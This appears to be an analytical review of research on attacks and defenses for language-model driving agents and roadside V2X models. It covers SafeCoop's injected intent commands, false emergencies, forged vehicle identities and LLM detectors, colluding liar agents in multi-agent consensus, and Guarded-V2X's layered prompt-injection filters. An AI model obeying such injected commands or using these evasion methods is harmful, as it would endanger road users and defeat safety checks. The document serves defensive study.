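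The third target is the statement of intent. The attacker picks a random line from a prepared list and puts it before the sender's genuine text. Some lines permit breaking traffic rules, such as by treating a red light as optional. Some are vague orders that fit almost any movement, and others describe false emergencies or road closures that call for quick action. Gao and colleagues also tried lines that state the sex, age or race of the sending car's driver, to see whether stereotypes affect the receiving model.

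Finally, the attacker adds normally distributed noise to vehicle data such as position, speed and heading. The noise is small enough to pass simple limit checks.

Most of the inserted intent lines are commands, which makes them adversarial prompts, and the sender's real plan stays in the message. None of the example lines makes a false promise about the sender's own next move, like the false "I will yield" at the junction. SafeCoop therefore provides little evidence about such promises, although they are the most obvious way to falsify an intent message.

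The paper also reports a single content-spoofing result for all these changes, so that result cannot separate the damage caused by commands, such as one to ignore a traffic light, from the damage caused by false reports, such as the invented motorcycle.

### Forged identities

The last attack also sends the false content from several invented cars. This is meant to make a claim look more credible, because several witnesses seem to confirm it. For example, an attacker could replay one old message under several identities, with different positions and speeds, to simulate a traffic jam. The main experiment combined content spoofing with three forged cars.

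SafeCoop tests how the models respond to bad messages and leaves protections such as encryption and protocol design to later work. If messages were digitally signed, the false text would have to come from a compromised sender, and an attacker would need several valid certificates to forge identities. A car's stock of short-lived certificates might supply them.

### How the driving score works

For each route, the driving score multiplies the percentage completed, $R$, by a factor $p_j$ for every infraction of type $j$, where $n_j$ is the number of such infractions:

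$$\text{driving score} = R \times \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the rules of a public driving competition, sets the factor at 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for another vehicle and 0.65 for a static object. SafeCoop's scoring closely resembles these rules. A car that completes 80% of its route and hits one vehicle scores 80 × 0.60 = 48, or 24 if it also hits a pedestrian. A car that stops halfway without hitting anything scores 50.

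The car that stopped halfway therefore scores higher than the one that drove 80% of the route and had one collision. According to CARLA Leaderboard, teams had learned to end runs early because driving on risked more penalties than standing still. In March 2025, the organizers introduced a version of the score in which penalties no longer multiply. SafeCoop, published seven months later, uses the older score, in which they do.

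*PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes the same distortion differently: a car with a constant rate of infractions can lose points by completing more of its route, especially on long routes. This effect was probably modest in SafeCoop because its runs lasted only about 90 seconds of simulated time.

A reckless car can also score higher than a careful one. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, placed two parked cars so close together that no vehicle could pass between them safely. One driving agent pushed through, hit the parked cars every time and averaged 52.2. Three agents that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. This matters for SafeCoop because stopping is often a reasonable response to a warning, even one that turns out to be false, but the score reflects only the lost distance.

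It is also unclear which infractions SafeCoop counts. Its printed list omits running red lights (0.70 in the official rules) and stop signs (0.80). This may be a mistake, since the list's last line appears twice. If SafeCoop does not count these infractions, a car that obeyed a false message permitting it to run a red light would lose points only if it then hit something.

### What the attacks did to the driving

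These are the results without any defense. Collisions are per kilometer.

| Condition | Driving score | Route completed (%) | Pedestrian collisions | Vehicle collisions | Static-object collisions | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest messages | 55.94 | 72.07 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 86.78 |
| No messages | 34.72 | 55.71 | 0.65 | 1.04 | 0.75 | 102.67 |
| Blocked messages | 39.60 | 58.02 | 0.88 | 1.49 | 0.48 | 94.64 |
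| Delayed or replayed | 42.30 | 58.08 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 86.40 |
| Falsified content | 30.31 | 42.63 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 90.31 |
| Falsified content and forged identities | 35.13 | 49.32 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 89.39 |

Falsified content lowered the driving score the most, by 46%, from 55.94 to 30.31. This is slightly below the 34.72 that the cars scored without communicating. Gao and colleagues describe malicious manipulation as highly harmful based on this drop. Their defense recovers most of the lost score.

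With falsified messages, route completion fell from 72.07% to 42.63%, but vehicle collisions hardly changed, at 0.51 and 0.55 per kilometer. Dividing the driving score by route completion gives a rough average penalty factor of 0.78 with honest messages and 0.71 with falsified ones. If the factor had stayed at 0.78, the lost distance alone would have lowered the score to about 33. On this estimate, nearly nine-tenths of the drop comes from cars not finishing their routes. The estimate is approximate because CARLA averages the scores of individual routes, which is not the same as multiplying the average completion by the average penalty.

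Cars that received false messages may have had fewer collisions per run. The combined rate for all three types of collision rose from 1.03 to 1.41 per kilometer, but the cars covered 41% less of their routes. Multiplying each rate by the share of the route completed gives about a fifth fewer collisions per run than with accurate messages. By the same estimate, collisions with static objects increased per run, because their rate per kilometer rose enough to outweigh the shorter distance.

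The deceived cars had fewer collisions of every type per kilometer than the cars without messages, but they scored lower because they completed 43% of the route, while the cars without messages completed 56%.

The published figures don't show why so many cars failed to finish. The runs lasted about as long as those with honest messages, so the cars made progress at little more than half the usual rate. That slow pace is consistent with cars braking for invented emergencies or creeping forward on vague orders. Some cars may also have strayed more than 30 meters from their assigned paths, which ends a run under the competition rules. A car stopped in a live lane is a hazard on a real road, but the experiment is better evidence that false text can obstruct traffic than that it causes crashes.

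When jamming blocked messages, the driving score stayed higher, at 39.60, but vehicle collisions nearly tripled to 1.49 per kilometer and pedestrian collisions more than doubled to 0.88. Both rates were higher than for cars that received no messages, possibly because an incomplete message can mention one hazard and omit another, so the description looks complete when it isn't. Jamming led to the most crashes of any of the attacks, even though it is the only one that requires no knowledge of what the messages say.

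Delayed and replayed messages lowered the score least, to 42.30. Route completion was almost the same as with blocked messages, but there were far fewer collisions with vehicles and pedestrians.

Gao and colleagues report no repeated runs and no error bars, and CARLA does not produce the same result every time. Pedestrians move differently even with the same random seed, according to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), so the effect of a setting shows only over multiple runs. Bulat and colleagues also found that a fixed seed does not reproduce a run. If average scores vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible on a scale from 0 to 100, the mean of 32 scenarios has a standard error of about 5 points. A drop of 25 points is much larger than this error, but the gap of 4.4 points between deceived and silent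 cars is not, so the evidence that false messages are worse than none is weak.

### Why did forged cars weaken the attack?

The driving score rose from 30.31 to 35.13 when three invented cars were added to the attack, although the forged identities were meant to make the false content more convincing. Gao and colleagues also tested ten invented cars, which gave a score of 37.78, and twenty, which gave 35.51.

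The improvement again came mostly from driving farther. With three forged cars, the real cars completed 49.32% of their routes instead of 42.63%. Vehicle collisions rose from 0.55 to 0.72 per kilometer and pedestrian collisions from 0.45 to 0.54, while collisions with static objects fell from 0.41 to 0.10.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the additional text gave the model more computation. A language model performs calculations at every token, which is a word or fragment of a word, so a longer input means more calculation before the answer, even if the added text is false or meaningless.

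To test this, the researchers took cars that received no messages and gave them rows of dots where the messages would have been. The driving score was 34.72 without dots, 35.24 with 1,024 dots and 40.02 with 4,096. The paper calls the dots tokens in its text and characters in its table, so the amount of added computation is uncertain.

This supports the explanation only weakly. Almost all of the gain appears at one setting, and 5.3 points is about as large as the chance variation estimated above. The dots went to cars that had no messages, whereas the anomaly concerns cars that read false ones. Even if dots help an isolated car, the forged messages may have helped for another reason.

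The length of the messages doesn't establish whether extra computation improves the scores either. At LangCoop's average of 1.8 kilobytes per message, three forged messages would add about 5,400 characters and twenty would add about 36,000, yet the scores for three and twenty forged cars are practically the same. The benefit of extra computation may level off, or the number of forged cars may have no consistent effect.

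Research on meaningless text, usually called filler tokens, supports the idea to some extent, but only under certain conditions. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024), which SafeCoop cites, reported that commercial models of the time, including Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on common question-answering and math benchmarks. The gains in that study came from small models with special training.

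Some newer models do benefit without such training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61% with filler. They also found intermediate results in the model's internal states at the filler positions, and changed its answers by swapping those states between problems. This is good evidence that a model can calculate while it reads dots. But filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer. In SafeCoop, the dots replaced other cars' messages, so any similar benefit would depend on where those messages appeared in the prompt.

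The effect also varies with the model and the filler. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models and found gains of up to 13 percentage points, but also large losses. Some word lists reduced Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from about 90% to nearly zero, as the model stopped using the required answer format. In one test on another model, the gain persisted even when the filler had no access to the question, so calculation about the question could not have caused it. Baherwani and colleagues do not attribute the gains to extra computation alone, because added tokens also change the positions of the other tokens and how much attention the model gives them. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) offers a related explanation, in which the tokens shift the model's internal activations.

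*Think Fast* (2026) found that filler had no overall effect across its benchmarks, though repeating the question moderately improved the results of GPT-5.4 and several Claude Opus models. Forged messages may be more like a repeated question than like dots. They describe the same road, and any part the attacker left unchanged could repeat true and useful information. In that case, the content of the messages would explain the higher score.

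None of these studies tested driving, and they mostly made the models answer without writing out their reasoning. LangCoop's cars do write out their reasoning, which raised their scores in Gao and colleagues' tests. Two cars scored 2.7 and 0.7 when the model gave driving commands directly, and 37.0 and 41.1 when it first described the scene, objects, goal and intention. A row of dots may help less when the model already writes this much text.

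The forged messages could also have interfered with each other. If each invented car sent its own random message, one might have urged the receiver to hurry while another told it to wait. A coordinated attacker would make all the messages support the same claim. To isolate the effect of computation, an experimenter could keep the one falsified message, replace the forged ones with dots of equal length, and repeat every run several times. If the dots raised the score as much as the forged cars did, extra computation would be a much stronger explanation.

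## Detecting a lying vehicle: the SafeCoop defense

Gao and colleagues also built a defense against these attacks. Before the driving model reads any messages, other language models examine each sender, and the car discards everything from senders they classify as malicious. These detectors ran on GPT-4.1, a larger model than the GPT-4.1-mini that drove the cars.

### Three checks on every sender

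The content check, which the paper calls a firewall, looks for harmful or manipulative text. The model is first given only the names of the fields in a message and picks those that could contain something dangerous, so it might not read a dangerous sentence in a field with a harmless name. It then reads the fields it picked and rates each from 1 (harmless) to 5 (dangerous). An instruction to ignore a red light should rate high. The sender gets the highest rating given to any of its fields.

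SafeCoop's camera check converts the sender's description to the receiver's viewpoint, and a model compares the result with the image from the receiver's front camera. The model looks for objects that appear in only one of the two and for objects the sender described wrongly. It must ignore anything outside the area that both cars can see. The worst field again determines the score. PoseGuard makes a similar comparison using coordinates instead of text and images. If the conversion misplaces an object, an honest sender can appear to be lying.

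The consensus check averages three comparisons. The first compares all the senders' messages with one another and flags any that contradict the majority. The second compares each message with the receiver's own description of the scene, and the third compares it with what the same sender reported a moment earlier. Each car stores recent messages for this purpose.

In the sample instructions they print for the camera and consensus checks, Gao and colleagues ask for a yes or no, so it is unclear how the models arrived at ratings from 1 to 5. The detectors also read the attacker's text, so the attacker could try to give them commands too. The tests don't cover this because the SafeCoop attacks targeted only the driving model.

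### How the scores combine

The receiver averages the three scores and excludes the sender if the result is above 2.5:

$$s = \frac{s_{\text{content}} + s_{\text{camera}} + s_{\text{consensus}}}{3}, \qquad \text{exclude if } s > 2.5$$

The paper calls $s$ a trust score, but a high trust score means distrust.

The following scores are invented to illustrate the rule. A sender with scores of 4, 2 and 2 averages 2.67, so the receiver excludes it. Suppose car A sends a calmly worded "I will yield" but plans to drive on. The content score is 1 because the message contains nothing harmful, and the camera score is 1 because camera images cannot disprove it. Even with a 5 on the consensus check, A averages 2.33, so the receiver does not exclude it.

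A 5 on the consensus check is also unlikely, because all three comparisons would have to give the highest rating. If only the comparison with earlier messages gives a 5 and the other two give a 1, the consensus score is (1 + 1 + 5) / 3 = 2.33 and A's overall average is 1.44.

The rule also lets some openly dangerous messages through. A sender whose text scores 5 on the content check and 1 on the other two also averages 2.33. Gao and colleagues score the content check by its worst field so that one dangerous field is enough to flag the sender. Averaging the three checks defeats this purpose, because even a 5 on one check can't exclude a sender unless another check scores above 1. A receiver could instead exclude anyone who scores 5 on any check, but this would also exclude more honest senders.

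### Why a promise is harder to check than an object

Any report of something the receiver can't see is hard to verify. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) calls this the verification asymmetry: a sender is most useful when it supplies what is missing from the receiver's view, which the receiver cannot reconstruct for itself.

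If A reports a motorcycle behind a truck, a third car may be able to see the spot and check the report, and B will see it a few seconds later. But no camera or honest witness can observe A's intention to yield, because it is part of A's own plan.

Comparing A's message with its earlier ones doesn't help much either. A liar can stay consistent by repeating the same promise, while an honest driver who changes plans because a pedestrian has stepped into the road could look suspicious.

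The remaining evidence is what A does next, which can also mislead. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (Kumar, 2026) tested how well language models infer intent from behavior. The models read a description of the traffic and chose whether to proceed, yield or stop, usually every half second of simulated time. In the hardest version of a junction scenario, a car that intends to drive on first brakes gently, as if to yield, then drives on as soon as the model starts to proceed. Between the easiest version and this one, DeepSeek V3.2's success rate fell from 90% to 60% and a Qwen3 model's fell from 90% to 40%. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed near 100%, apparently because it waited for the other car to commit.

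But a car can also fail by waiting too long. When pedestrians stepped toward the road and sometimes stopped short, Gemini succeeded in only 49% of runs, and the weakest model, DeepSeek, mostly failed by never getting past the crossing. Kumar's cars exchanged no radio messages, so the benchmark doesn't show how a model would weigh a sender's stated intent against its movement.

There may also be too little time to wait. Suppose B approaches the junction at 50 km/h and A pulls out, accelerating at 2 m/s². In the second A takes to move its first meter, B covers 14 meters. If a language model then needs 0.74 seconds to detect the contradiction, B travels another 10 meters, and braking at 8 m/s² takes 12 more. B can stop in time only if it was at least 36 meters away when A started to move. Conventional emergency braking could react sooner because it responds to A's movement without evaluating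 the message.

### What the defense recovered

Gao and colleagues tested the defense in the same simulated scenarios they used to test the attacks. F1, explained below, measures how accurately the receiver identified the attackers.

| Attack | Driving score without defense | Driving score with defense | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified content | 30.31 | 51.27 | 62.25 |
| Falsified content and forged identities | 35.13 | 52.62 | 67.32 |
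| Delayed or replayed messages | 42.30 | 46.26 | 33.43 |
| Blocked messages | 39.60 | Not tested | 51.05 |

The cars scored 55.94 with honest messages, so the defense recovered more than four-fifths of the points lost to falsified content, whether or not the attacker also forged identities. The researchers did not test how the defense affected driving when messages were blocked, because a filter cannot restore a message that never arrived.

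Most of the recovery came from cars driving farther. Under falsified content, route completion rose from 42.63% to 62.53%, which by itself would account for roughly two-thirds of the gain. Collisions per kilometer fell only slightly, from 0.55 to 0.49 with vehicles and from 0.45 to 0.40 with pedestrians. This pattern is expected, because the false text had mainly kept cars from finishing their routes. With forged identities, runs also lengthened from 89 to 108 seconds of simulated time, which Gao and colleagues attribute to more cautious driving.

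The four-point gain against delayed and replayed messages is about as large as the chance variation between runs, and the cars got no farther along their routes than before. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the defense helps against replays.

The experiments also do not include a run with the defense on and no attacker. When the filter wrongly excludes an honest car, other cars lose its warnings, and cars with no messages at all scored only 34.72. On a real road almost all senders would be honest, so the harm from false alarms in ordinary traffic could matter more than the recovery under attack.

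### How well it identified the attackers

F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of excluded senders that really were attackers, and recall is the share of attackers that the receiver excluded:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Quite different detectors can have an F1 of 67%. A detector that catches every attacker but also excludes one honest car for each one it catches has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives 67%. A detector that never accuses an honest car but misses half the attackers gets the same score. Gao and colleagues report neither precision nor recall, so it isn't clear which of these their detector is closer to.

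F1 rises with the share of attackers, which makes the two attacks hard to compare. The higher score with forged identities therefore doesn't show that forged cars are easier to spot. If a receiver hears from three real cars, one of which is lying, excluding all three gives an F1 of 50%. If three forged cars join them, four of the six senders are false, and excluding everyone gives 80%, which is higher than the measured 67.32%. The real detector clearly didn't exclude everyone, or the driving score would have fallen to about the level of cars without messages.

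Gao and colleagues also added the checks one at a time. Against falsified content with forged identities, the content check alone raised the driving score from 35.13 to 49.29. Adding the camera check raised it to 51.78, and adding the consensus check raised it to 52.62. F1 rose from 55.24% to 62.13% and then 67.32%. The content check probably did well because most of the inserted intent lines were commands, so it may not work as well against a calm, false statement such as "I will yield".

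Vehicle collisions per kilometer rose from 0.43 with the content check alone to 0.65 with all three checks, still below the 0.72 without any defense. The additional checks let the cars get farther but did not make each kilometer safer, although single runs are not enough to be sure.

Replayed messages were the hardest to detect. The content check reached an F1 of only 14.72%, because an old but genuine message contains nothing harmful. The camera check raised this to 28.61% and the consensus check to 33.43%. Gao and colleagues attribute these low scores to current models' limited ability to reason about time.

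The speed of detection is uncertain because the paper reports it in two units. The text defines first-detection time as the average number of steps before the receiver first identifies an attacker, with 500 counted for an attacker it never identifies, but two of the results tables give it in seconds. The averages for the full defense range from 1.55 to 2.10. If these are steps, the receiver flagged almost every attacker at least once and very early, since one miss in a hundred would add about five steps to the average. The low F1 for replays would then mean that the receiver kept losing track of attackers it had already found. If they are seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 22 to 29 meters before the first detection.

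### Accuracy and delay of different models

The results above depend on the model that runs the checks. Gao and colleagues compared six models against falsified content with forged identities. The three checks run in parallel, so the total delay is close to that of the slowest, which was always the camera check.

| Detector | F1 (%) | Delay (s) | Distance covered at 50 km/h (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
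| GPT-4.1-nano | 6.85 | 1.01 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.48 | 0.73 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 51.35 | 2.81 | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.32 | 0.98 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.51 | 3.10 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.65 | 0.74 | 10 |

GPT-4.1-mini drove the cars in these tests but was nearly useless as a detector, so a car might need a stronger model to check its messages than to drive. GPT-4.1-nano was slower than GPT-4.1-mini and no faster than GPT-4.1, so choosing a smaller model doesn't reliably save time.

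Gao and colleagues put the requirement for real-time driving at 20 to 500 milliseconds, and none of the six models met it. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 meters in half a second. The simulator waited for the detectors as it did for the driving models, so the recovered driving scores include no penalty for the delay. A real car would have to either hold back each message until the checks finished, delaying every genuine warning, or act on it immediately and risk having to reverse the decision.

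These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably detect more. No one appears to have published the same comparison with newer models, but a related test suggests that delays persist as models improve. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) gave spoken driving commands to several models through an open-source system that turns speech into vehicle control. GPT-5.2 took 3.09 seconds on average and Claude Opus 4.5 took 3.65. Claude Sonnet 4 needed no longer than that for SafeCoop's checks, though the tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. A smaller model trained only to check messages might be much faster, as the imitation model in CoopReflect was for driving.

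### When the witnesses agree on a lie

Comparing senders with one another works as long as most of them are honest. Suppose three honest cars report a clear junction and four forged cars report a crash in it. The false report is in the majority, so the comparison flags the honest cars and clears the forged ones. Gao and colleagues recognize this weakness, which is why they included the comparison with the receiver's own account.

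Averaging limits the damage in this case. An honest car that scores 5 for contradicting the majority and 1 on everything else ends up with 1.44, and the receiver keeps accepting its messages. But a lone liar that contradicts an honest majority and passes every other check also gets 1.44, so the comparison meant to catch isolated liars can't exclude one unless other checks also flag it.

Computer scientists have long known how many liars a group can tolerate. As Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, explain, a method that guarantees agreement among $N$ participants, of whom $B$ may lie, exists only if

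$$N \geq 3B + 1$$

Four cars can therefore tolerate one liar. SafeCoop's three forged identities make the group appear to have seven cars, but tolerating three liars would require ten.

Language models may fail to agree even when the group is large enough to tolerate its liars. Anand and Pappas had 15 honest agents, all running a small Llama model, try to settle on the same whole number between 0 and 50. With two liars, well within the limit, they agreed in only one of ten trials at the standard setting. When each agent ignored the most extreme numbers before choosing its own, they agreed in all ten. The liars pushed toward the ends of the range, and Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer liar could get past the filter by staying among the honest values. Discarding extremes also requires several senders to report the same quantity, but only A can report whether A will yield.

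Liars who start a discussion in the minority can still win a majority. *GroupGuard* (2026) describes colluding agents that create a false consensus and mislead an honest agent, whereas liars with unrelated arguments are easier to refute. Luo, Zheng and colleagues measured this in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (May 2026), using quiz questions rather than vehicles. Five agents, two of them malicious, discussed each question for three rounds and then voted. The two liars argued for the same wrong answer, so they needed to convince only one of the three honest agents to give it a majority.

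In the coordinated version, each liar also read its partner's latest argument. It endorsed the argument if it was strong and invented a better one if it was weak. Coordination made the liars more damaging, but they did most of the damage even without it. Averaged over three models and three question sets, the groups answered 35.67% of questions correctly when the liars worked independently and 30.33% when they coordinated. The groups chose the liars' answer in 61% and 67% of cases, respectively.

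The defense that Luo and colleagues propose, called STAR, examines each message sentence by sentence. A language model marks every sentence as true or false and states its confidence from 0 to 1. The suspicion score of agent $i$ is the sum of the confidence values $\rho_{i,m}$ for all its sentences $m$ marked as false:

$$\Omega_i = \sum_{m\,\text{marked false}} \rho_{i,m}$$

If the score exceeds 0.3, STAR adds a correction to each false sentence, leaves the rest of the message in place and excludes the agent from the final vote. With STAR, the average share of correct answers under coordinated attack rose from 30% to about 70%. Exclusion alone raised the share to only 42%, because the honest agents had already seen the false arguments, while corrections alone raised it to 63%. The defense roughly doubled the text the models had to process.

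A car could benefit from judging sentences separately. SafeCoop discards everything from an excluded sender, including an accurate warning about a pedestrian, while sentence-level repair could keep the warning and drop the false claim. But STAR's verifier relies on what a language model already knows, which is often enough for a quiz question. No training data can show whether A will yield at this junction, so the verifier would have no correct sentence to replace the lie.

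STAR at least assigns the confidence values itself. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticizes an earlier consensus method for relying on agents' self-reported confidence, which a liar can overstate. SafeCoop's translation step has a similar weakness because it derives confidence from the sender's wording, so a lying car that invents an exact distance gets a higher value than an honest car that writes "nearby".

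Vehicles that share sensor data can detect an attack without an honest majority by comparing their current detections with recent ones. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *All Vehicles Can Lie* on cars that combine features from their laser scanners, with up to four of five vehicles compromised, possibly including the receiver. Detected objects normally change little from one frame to the next. The similarity between successive frames was about 0.8 without an attack and rarely more than 0.3 with one.

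When the similarity drops, the receiver splits the vehicles into two groups and checks whether each group's combined data still matches the last good frame. A group passes only if it contains no attacker. With $k$ attackers and random groups, this happens with a probability of about $2^{-k}$, so the share of passes, $\eta$, shows how many attackers there are:

$$k \approx \log_2 \frac{1}{\eta}$$

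If a quarter of the checks pass, there are probably two attackers, and the suspects are the vehicles that never appear in a passing group. In simulated data, the method found every attacker, taking about two to four frames on average. With two of five vehicles compromised, it recovered 79% to 87% of the lost detection accuracy, depending on the attack, but wrongly flagged honest vehicles 6% of the time.

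The method assumes that the first frame is correct. A car meeting A for the first time at a junction has no earlier honest statement of A's plan to compare with. Plans can also change much more abruptly than the positions of objects on the road.

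## Filtering text that carries a valid signature: Guarded-V2X

Language models at roadside units can also read V2X messages, summarize them, assist traffic operators and advise on decisions. A driver or traffic manager may act on what these models write, although the models do not brake or steer. Dewangan and Msahli proposed Guarded-V2X in August 2026 to protect them.

*V2X-LLM* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated a model of this kind with data from a road corridor in Madison, Wisconsin. The model described the traffic, predicted signal changes and gave route advice. Software sorted the numbers in the radio messages into fixed categories, such as vehicle speed and signal timing, and the model used them to complete prepared sentences. A false speed could therefore have misled the model, but without free text in the messages, an attacker had no obvious place to put a command.

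### Where free text enters

Dewangan and Msahli list four sources of free text: advisories from roadside units, text fields in Europe's hazard notifications, notes that operators type into their dashboards, and companion apps.

Some of these leave little room for text. In the hazard notification, the fields for dangerous goods include a company name of at most 24 characters, according to the message definitions published by ROS, a robotics software project. The American Traveler Information Message is less restrictive. *Infrastructure Connectivity Certification Test Procedures for Infrastructure-Based Connected Automated Vehicle Components* (Yoseph, Balse and colleagues, 2020), a test plan, lists a text item alongside the coded phrases for advisories, work zones, signs, speed limits and exit services.

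Road agency staff can compose these messages in a web browser. According to USDOT's *A Web-Based and Open-Source Tool to Simplify Traveler Information Message Development*, they place a sign on a map, set its content and times, and paste the encoded result into a roadside unit. If the unit signs whatever staff load into it, anyone who takes over a staff account can make the unit broadcast a false advisory with a valid signature.

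Guarded-V2X is meant for the case in which a message passes the signature check, which covers only its origin and integrity, and the model's output still breaks the operator's policy. With $m$ for the message, $\sigma$ for its signature, $f$ for the model and $P$ for the set of outputs the policy permits, the attack condition is

$$\text{Verify}(m, \sigma) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad f(m) \notin P$$

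A lie that leads to a permitted output does not meet this condition.

Dewangan and Msahli sort the attacks into five families. Direct injection places a command for the model in a single message. Two-turn injection splits the attack across two messages, so that neither has to look dangerous by itself. Tool escalation is an attempt to make the model use a function it should not use for that message, such as changing an electronic sign. Obfuscation hides the command in another language or an unusual spelling. Long-context drift surrounds the model's instructions with so much other material that they lose their influence.

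### One advisory, five layers

Suppose a roadside unit receives a signed notice about roadworks. Most of it is genuine, but an attacker has added a sentence instructing the model to report that the road is clear.

The first layer is a rule filter that stops the notice if the added sentence contains known attack wording. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against relying on lists of such wording because an attacker can rephrase a command in endless ways.

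If the notice passes, a small language model with 110 million parameters gives it a risk score $s(x)$, and the system blocks it if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. Dewangan and Msahli choose the threshold that minimizes the expected cost of both kinds of error:

$$C(\tau) = c_{\text{fp}} \Pr[s(x) \geq \tau \mid \text{harmless}] + c_{\text{fn}} \Pr[s(x) < \tau \mid \text{attack}]$$

Here $c_{\text{fp}}$ is the penalty for blocking a harmless message and $c_{\text{fn}}$ the penalty for missing an attack. At the chosen threshold of 0.42, the classifier blocked 2.7% of harmless messages and missed 2.0% of attacks. At 0.55, it blocked 1.2% of harmless messages but missed 6.9% of attacks. The paper also reports 2.4% missed attacks at a threshold of 0.30, which cannot be right for the same classifier and data, because lowering the threshold cannot increase the number of missed attacks.

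The third layer lets the main model retrieve documents only from a signed collection, and the system compares each document's digest with an approved list. The attacker therefore cannot plant a second document that backs up the false claim. Dewangan and Msahli write that this keeps untrusted text away from the model, but that can only be true of retrieved documents, because the model still has to read the notice itself to summarize it.

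The main model, which has 13 billion parameters, must then give its decision in JSON, a text format of named fields and values. Software rejects any output that does not fit a fixed schema. For example, if the schema allows only "warn", "ask an operator" and "discard" as actions, the software rejects any other action that the added sentence causes the model to output.

Finally, several judges, some rule-based and some language models, vote on the decision. They receive the type of action, the risk score and the name of any tool the model has selected, but none of the original text, so the attacker has no direct way to give them commands. Without the text, however, the judges also cannot detect that the model has misread the notice, and the decision will look ordinary to them if the added sentence has led the model to choose a permitted action with a low risk score.

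With $L$ layers, of which layer $i$ misses a share $P_i$ of attacks, the chance of getting past all of them would be

$$P_{\text{bypass}} = \prod_{i=1}^{L} P_i$$

if the layers failed independently. Four layers that each miss 10% would together miss one attack in 10,000. But if the same unusual wording defeats all four, they miss 10%. Dewangan and Msahli acknowledge that failures may be linked in this way and call the formula optimistic.

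### Why a fixed format differs from a refusal

A format check runs in ordinary software, which does not follow instructions in the messages it checks. If an operator instead instructs the model to refuse suspicious requests, the model has to recognize the attack and follow that instruction while reading text written to make it do the opposite. The model has no built-in boundary between the operator's instruction and the attacker's text.

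Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, tested the weaker approach on a ticket-selling assistant. They gave the model a list of permitted web addresses and told it to refuse all others. This stopped every command typed directly into the chat in all seven models tested. When they hid the command in a customer review instead, Llama 3.3 followed it in all ten trials, up from six without the extra instructions. The instructions reduced GPT-oss's count from five of ten to none, and the other five models never followed the hidden command either way. They recommend letting the application choose the address, so that protection does not depend on the model following instructions.

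Guarded-V2X applies the same principle to the model's output, but the protection depends on the fields. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) have one model read the untrusted text and a second model choose the action. The first can pass on only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, none of which can hold a new command. In three case studies, this lowered the attack success rate to zero, from 31.7% for a shopping assistant, 63.0% for a calendar assistant and 98.9% for a program that repairs software. The shopping and calendar assistants worked as well as before, but the repair program fixed 45.0% of faults, down from 68.3%, because the second model could no longer read the fault report.

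Valid JSON can also contain a free-text field, and a summary of a road message is free text. A schema can require a summary and limit its length, but it cannot control what information the summary gives the driver. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a similar gap in an office assistant. If the steps of a task are fixed in advance, injected calendar text cannot add a step, but it can still change the content of an email the assistant sends.

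An operator could close this gap by replacing the summary with codes for lane closures, speed limits and so on. The output would then resemble the numeric messages V2X already has, and it would lose the unusual details that are the main reason to use a language model.

### What the tests found

Dewangan and Msahli built a dataset of 20,000 simulated texts based on roadside advisories, operator instructions, maintenance notices and message summaries. Half of the texts are attacks. They compared Guarded-V2X with five other defenses. One is a safety prompt, a fixed instruction to follow policy and refuse unsafe actions. Another is a simple guardrail that checks the output format and blocks a list of forbidden actions, but lets the model reason freely. The other three, PromptGuard, PIGuard and CAPTURE, are existing guards for language models in general. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*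 (2026) describes PIGuard as a detector trained to avoid rejecting harmless text that contains typical attack words.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Harmless messages blocked (%) | Delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt | 22.6 | 0.0 | 2 |
| Simple guardrail | 14.3 | 3.2 | 91 |
| PIGuard | 11.2 | 3.8 | 189 |
| CAPTURE | 9.7 | 5.3 | 211 |
| PromptGuard | 8.4 | 4.1 | 142 |
| Guarded-V2X | 0.0 | 2.7 | 118 |

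The zero comes from 500 two-turn attacks, none of which produced an unsafe output. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in 500 is $(1-p)^{500}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/500} \approx 0.6\%$$

At that rate, an attacker who could try 100 times would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. The bound is probably also too low, because scripts generated the attacks by varying existing texts. If the 500 trials amounted to only 50 distinct attacks, the bound would be about 6%. Across all attack families, Dewangan and Msahli report a nonzero success rate below 5%.

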